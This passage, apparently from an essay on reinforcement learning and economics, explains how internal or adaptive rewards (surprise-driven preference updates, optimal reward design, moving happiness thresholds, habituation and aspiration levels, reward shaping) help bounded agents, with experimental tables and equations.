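Nobody has to know the figure of 1.6 in advance. Cohen and Axelrod let the extra value w change in response to surprise. If D is the actual output minus the forecast, the manager updates w after each round:

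$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{x_t}\cdot\frac{D_t}{x_t}$$

A manager who raises x and gets more output than expected comes to like production more. One who lowers x and gets less than expected also comes to like it more, because the two negative signs cancel. Only these two cases occur in this factory, because raising x spreads the theft over more units, so output exceeds a forecast based on the old average, and lowering x has the opposite effect. The rule therefore always raises w, which is the right direction. A manager with a fixed preference ends with an output of 16 from any of the starting points below, while the rule gives these results.

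| Starting x | Final w | Final x | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.39 | 16.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 4.70 | 16.91 |
| 20 | 4.10 | 6.42 | 14.97 |

A manager who starts at 4 is never surprised and so never improves. One who starts at a very high level is so surprised that w overshoots. Cohen and Axelrod found that the changing manager did better over a wide range of starting points, and that the result depended on the size of the loss relative to the starting x.

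They judged the factory by its output, because a manager who likes production more will report more satisfaction from the same x. They also wanted the change to be an improvement under both the old and new preferences. Moving x from 4 to 5 passes this test, since it raises the total from 16 to 17 under the old preference and from 22.4 to 25 under the new one, where w is 1.6. However, the manager could not have applied the test beforehand, because with b estimated at 8, the forecast for x = 5 is only 15, and the manager would have rejected the change.

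The surprise rule doesn't require the manager to suspect a constant loss. A manager who did suspect one could calculate it from the results of two different choices of x, then correct the belief and leave the preference alone. The new preference also lowers output once the manager learns about the theft. A manager who knows about it and still values labour at an extra 1.6 chooses x = 5.8 and produces 16.36, while the old preference would now produce 17.

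### Choosing a reward to suit an agent's limits

Cohen and Axelrod wrote their rule by hand for one factory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned the idea into a general design problem, which Sorg later named the optimal reward problem. The designer takes the agent's limits as given and searches a set of possible internal rewards:

$$R_I^{*} = \arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\text{objective return}\ \big|\ \text{the limited agent pursues } R\,\bigr]$$

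The set of candidate internal rewards includes the objective reward, so the best internal reward scores at least as high as the objective reward.

One of their experiments used a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees its own position and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It learns a model of its world by counting what follows each action, and it can plan any number of steps ahead. But it treats the current observation as the full state, so it can't take into account which corridors it has already checked.

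The alternative internal reward has two parts, one for eating and one for variety. The variety part is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same observed situation. It is 0 if the bird repeats the action on the next step and 0.95 if it repeats it after 20 steps. The search produced a weight of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety.

| Agent | Worms per step |
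|---|---|
| Pursues worms only | 0.0000086 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Pursues mostly variety | 0.0745 |
| Keeps a belief about where the worm is | 0.1153 |

Over the 200,000 steps of each trial, the bird that pursued only worms ate about two, while the bird that pursued mostly variety ate about 14,900. This is probably because the first bird assumes that an action it has never tried will change nothing, so it sees no value in unexplored corridors. It returns to where it last ate, but no worm will appear there until it has eaten somewhere else. Pursuing variety leads the second bird to visit all three corridors, even though its model is no better at predicting where the worm is.

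The belief-tracking agent is a POMDP planner that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal, so comparing it with the bird shows how much the missing memory would improve performance. With the internal reward, the bird achieved about 65% of that agent's performance, even though its planner had no better way to represent where the worm was.

This bird's reward is a fixed function of its history, but its preferences look transient to someone who sees only the current observation. The bird finds the left turn attractive now, unattractive a moment later and attractive again after a while. If the state included the time since each action, the reward function would be stationary, and the bird would rank two complete histories the same way every day of its life. Only its situation changes, as it does when a forager becomes hungry.

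An internal reward can also depend on the agent's own prediction errors. In another experiment, the grid had a dark room of two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. An agent that pursued only worms kept entering the room because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, but it kept coming out on the side where it had entered. Sorg and colleagues tried an internal reward that penalised the agent for going where its predictions had recently been wrong and gave it a small bonus for rarely tried actions so that it would build a model. This agent learned to go the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the agent that pursued only worms. The best possible agent that avoided the room ate 0.0903.

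The reward weights found for the dark room also worked in a different world, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. They scored 0.0782 there, close to the 0.0806 scored by weights chosen for the fan. This suggests that a reward can suit a type of limit and not just a single map, but the evidence is modest because both worlds were small and the agent's model was wrong in only one place in each.

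Some helpful internal rewards do not vary with experience. The last experiment used a standard control problem in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm to raise its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip at each moment helped at almost every level of detail in its representation, and this reward depends only on the current state. So a limited agent may need a different reward, but not necessarily one that changes with experience. A changing reward is useful when it can supply information missing from the agent's own summary, such as where the agent has been or how reliable its model is.

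Sorg and colleagues tested what happens as a limit disappears by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, every reward produces random behaviour, so the choice of reward makes no difference. With eight or more steps, the bird can always plan a path to the worm, and the objective reward is already optimal. Between these extremes, the best internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. They conjecture that an agent with no limits never needs a separate internal reward. This is close to true by definition, because an agent that can carry out any policy can carry out the best one.

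The experiments found the reward by simulating the agent many times with different weights and counting worms, which requires a copy of the world and a way to measure the objective. A limited agent may have neither. Sorg developed a method that adjusts the internal reward while the agent runs, using an amount of computation per step proportional to what the agent already uses. Sorg also derived a reward mathematically for an agent that keeps full probabilistic beliefs about its world but can't plan with them properly. This agent receives a bonus proportional to the variance of its beliefs. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns, and the agent provably explores efficiently.

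### A scale that moves with what is on offer

For animals, the designer is natural selection, and the objective is reproduction. Rayo and Becker (2004), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, ask which happiness function would best motivate an individual who chooses actions by their expected happiness. They assume that happiness V is bounded, with limits set at 0 and 1, and that individuals make small random errors when they compare two actions. Selection then favours the function that makes happiness fall as much as possible when an individual departs slightly from the best action.

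Let m be the average output of the best action, and let g be the probability density of luck, which has a single peak at zero. The effect of a small change in average output on expected happiness is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \int V(y)\,\bigl(-g'(y-m)\bigr)\,dy$$

The density g rises to its peak and then falls, so the factor in brackets is negative when output is below m and positive when it is above. The integral is largest when V is 0 everywhere below m and 1 everywhere above it, which means that feeling jumps from its lowest to its highest level at the expected result.

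A forager choosing between two plans shows how changing rewards can help an agent with limited perception. The plans yield 10 and 12 berries on average, and each harvest is equally likely to fall anywhere within 5 berries of its plan's average. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 at no berries to 1 at 100, the plans differ by only 0.02 in expected happiness, which a small error could easily hide. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 11 berries, the plans have a 40% and a 60% chance of reaching that threshold, so their expected happiness differs by 0.2.

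Suppose berries become plentiful, and the plans yield 30 and 32. Both always exceed the old jump, so the forager has no reason to prefer the better plan until the jump moves to about 31. The best place for the jump depends on everything that helps predict a good result. If luck carries over from one period to the next, last period's output is the best forecast, and the forager gets used to what it has. If all foragers suffer from the same bad weather, its neighbours' average harvest shows how much of a poor result was due to the weather, and the forager compares itself with them. When both are true, Rayo and Becker derive that a lasting rise in the neighbours' harvests makes the forager unhappy only for a while, because it gets used to their success as well as its own.

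Their model describes where selection should end up but includes no mechanism for moving the jump. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) provides one for a related limit on perception. Its agent sorts rewards into a few grades, separated by thresholds, and can't tell apart two rewards in the same grade. When choosing between two rewards drawn at random from the same distribution, the agent picks the one with the higher grade and tosses a coin if the grades are equal.

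With one threshold at the median, the two rewards get the same grade half the time. In those cases the agent chooses at random and is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 25%. If all rewards then rise above the threshold, the agent chooses at random every time, and its error rate rises to 50% and stays there until the threshold moves.

The adjustment rule needs very little information. Whenever a reward arrives, the thresholds on either side of it move towards each other by a small fixed step. A single threshold moves up after each reward above it and down after each reward below it, so it settles near the median, where the two are equally common. Suppose rewards used to lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, with the threshold at 0.25, and now lie between 0.5 and 1. Every reward is now above the threshold, so the agent can't tell them apart. With a step of 0.01, the threshold takes 25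 rewards to reach 0.5, and until then the agent chooses blindly. A larger step would shorten this period but make the threshold fluctuate more afterwards. A forager faces the same trade-off when it tracks a changing world with a constant step size.

Confusing two rewards matters more when they are far apart, so fewer errors don't always mean a smaller loss. Robson and colleagues therefore give a second rule, in which a threshold moves with a probability equal to the square root of the gap between it and its neighbour. This rule closes wide gaps sooner and is nearly optimal when there are many thresholds. The first rule is cruder, but it does almost as well in their simulations and requires less of the agent.

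Under the first rule, average utility always returns to its old level, however much rewards improve. This is the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to better conditions and end up no happier than before. In one simulation with nine thresholds, rewards shifted sharply towards the top of their range. A reward of 0.5 had been average, but after the shift only 3% of rewards were worse, and the agent came to value it much less.

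Moving thresholds have a drawback by the outside measure. When rewards rise steadily, the thresholds lag behind and the agent is pleased with most of what it gets. When rewards fall, the thresholds are too high and the agent is disappointed. In another simulation, an agent got more utility from a period of rising rewards than from one of falling rewards, even though the falling sequence, when reversed, was higher than the rising one at every step. An agent that chose between whole sequences by how they felt could pick the one with lower rewards.

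Adapting matters less when an agent can discriminate more finely between rewards. With N well-placed thresholds, the error rate is 1/(2(N + 1)), which is 5% for nine thresholds and 0.5% for 99. Suppose an agent has 99 evenly spaced thresholds that can't move, and all rewards now fall in the top tenth of the range. It can still distinguish ten grades of reward, and it errs 5% of the time. Adapting would reduce its error rate by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for the agent with one threshold.

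### Habituation and comparison

A scale that moves can also help an agent that can tell rewards apart perfectly well but doesn't know where to find them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simple learning agents an internal reward with three parts:

$$f_t = c_1 r_t + c_2\,\bigl(r_t - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr) + c_3\,(r_t-\rho)$$

Here r is the objective reward. The second term models habituation by subtracting Q, the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took. The third models comparison with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The agents learned from f by Q-learning and usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acted at random. For each kind of world, a search over the weights and ρ found the combination with which agents collected the most objective reward.

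The first worlds were seven-by-seven grids with walls, some poison and one square of food. The agent could see exactly where it was. In one version it could stay on the food, in another it landed on a random square after each meal, and in a third the food moved every 1,250 steps. Lifetimes differed between versions, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| World | Objective reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
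|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands elsewhere after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps an agent explore because it makes the agent value familiar empty squares less. An agent that pursues only the objective reward values every empty square at zero, whether or not it has been there, so it moves at random until it finds the food. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each visit to an empty square lowers the agent's reward by 0.95. Squares it hasn't visited still have a value of zero, so it prefers to go to those.

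When the food moves, the agent has difficulty giving up on the old place. With a discount factor of 0.99, a square that yields a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the first agent, which needs many fruitless visits to lower that estimate enough to leave. For the agent with an aspiration of 0.95, the same square is worth only 0.05/0.01 = 5, and with habituation added at full weight it is worth about 1.04. The agent then leaves after one or two fruitless visits.

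When food was scarce on a larger grid, the comparing agent collected 103, more than any agent without comparison but less than the 130 of an agent that also habituated. To find out why, Dubey and colleagues simplified the grid so that each meal sent the agent back to its starting square. The agent had passed through that square so often, each time receiving less than it aspired to, that it began to avoid the food that would send it back. From the square beside the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects very little finds an empty square better than expected. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also worked.

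The next tests used bandits with ten options and noisy rewards. One agent had a fixed aspiration level, and another had a level that changed on a schedule found by search.

| Options | Objective reward only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Nearly alike | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Shuffled once, halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
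| Drifting at every step | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

When the options were nearly alike, comparison did not help, and the agents received less internal reward throughout. When the options drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level worked worse than none. The agent that collected the most objective reward in that setting raised its aspiration level by 0.005 at every step, from 1.5 to about 26.5 after 5,000 steps, even as its internal reward kept falling.

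Dubey and colleagues suggest that this may be why people are so hard to satisfy. The simulations make the suggestion plausible, but they don't test it on people, and the designers set the aspiration levels with knowledge of the world that no parent or culture has. There is also reason to doubt that the gains on the grids came from a changing reward at all. If one puts f into the Q-learning rule, with step size α and discount factor γ, and collects the terms, writing c for the sum of the three weights, the update becomes

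$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha(1+c_2)\left[\frac{c\,r_t - c_3\rho}{1+c_2} + \frac{\gamma}{1+c_2}\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with an unchanging reward, and habituation amounts to a larger step size and a smaller discount factor. In the world with moving food, the best agent had c₂ = 0.1, so its discount factor was 0.99/1.1 = 0.9 and it looked about 10 steps ahead instead of 100. That is sensible if the food may soon move. Its preferences also differ from those of an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, since it would take 10 berries now over 15 in five steps and the other agent would not. But this difference stays the same from the first step to the last.

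Comparison now subtracts a constant from every reward. When a process never ends, this lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The subtraction matters only because the agent's estimates start at zero, which is now too high for most squares. For an agent that only compares, subtracting ρ leads to the same choices as leaving the reward alone and starting every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 for an aspiration of 0.9. Comparison with a fixed aspiration level is therefore equivalent to optimistic starting values, provided the values match, although Dubey and colleagues report that it can't be reduced to them. The aversion to food fits this reading, because in their four-square illustration the agent had returned to the best policy by the hundredth step, as expected if the problem was in its estimates and not in its goals.

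The grid experiments compared agents that could in effect choose their discount factor and starting estimates with an agent that could choose neither. Dubey and colleagues held the discount factor at 0.99 for every agent, and they say they didn't study how it interacts with habituation and comparison. No fixed setting of these two parameters reproduces the effect of the rising aspiration level in the drifting bandit. As the level rises, each new reward counts for less than an equal reward would have earlier, so the estimates for recently tried options fall below those for neglected ones, and the agent tries the neglected ones again. It behaves much like the bird that prefers variety. But the same aspiration level applies to all ten options at any given moment, so an agent that knew their current values would rank them the same way with or without it.

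Better exploration removes much of the advantage of altering the reward. When the options were clearly different and didn't change, a standard algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate collected 4,876, more than any agent with an altered reward. It fell behind the comparing agents after the options were shuffled, because it is designed for options that stay fixed.

### Means that have become ends

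A forager with perfect memory and unlimited planning would also visit corridors it hadn't checked lately, but only because the worm might be there. The bird with the altered reward values variety in itself. Whether it has a different preference or just a different way to satisfy the same one depends on what it would do if it knew everything.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a class of internal reward, called reward shaping, that can speed up learning without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a number Φ, and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. Along any path, the agent gains each state's number when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

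Sorg shows that limited agents sometimes need different ends, because shaping is not always enough. Shaping is not adapted to what the agent can and can't do, and for some agents and worlds even the best shaping reward leads to worse results than an internal reward that isn't restricted to shaping. Those agents do best by the outside measure when they pursue something that an ideal agent ought not to pursue.

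Adaptive scales can change an agent's perception or its preferences. In the model of Robson and colleagues, more is always at least as good as less, so moving a threshold can turn a preference between two known rewards into a tie, or a tie into a preference, but can never reverse a preference. The agent's goals stay the same, and only its ability to tell rewards apart changes. An adaptive scale can reverse preferences between gambles, however, if the agent judges them by expected happiness, as it does in the model of Rayo and Becker. Suppose a forager whose happiness jumps at 8 berries is offered 10 for certain or a coin toss between 5 and 20. It takes the certain 10. Once it is used to plenty and the jump has moved to 15, it takes the toss, because 10 now falls below the jump and the toss might give it 20. It has learned nothing new about either offer, so this is a change of preference by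 the test of asking the same question on two dates.

An observer could test whether the bird has come to value variety for its own sake by putting the worm in plain view. A bird that values variety only as a means of finding the worm goes straight to it, while one that values variety itself has a reason to take the corridor it hasn't walked down lately.
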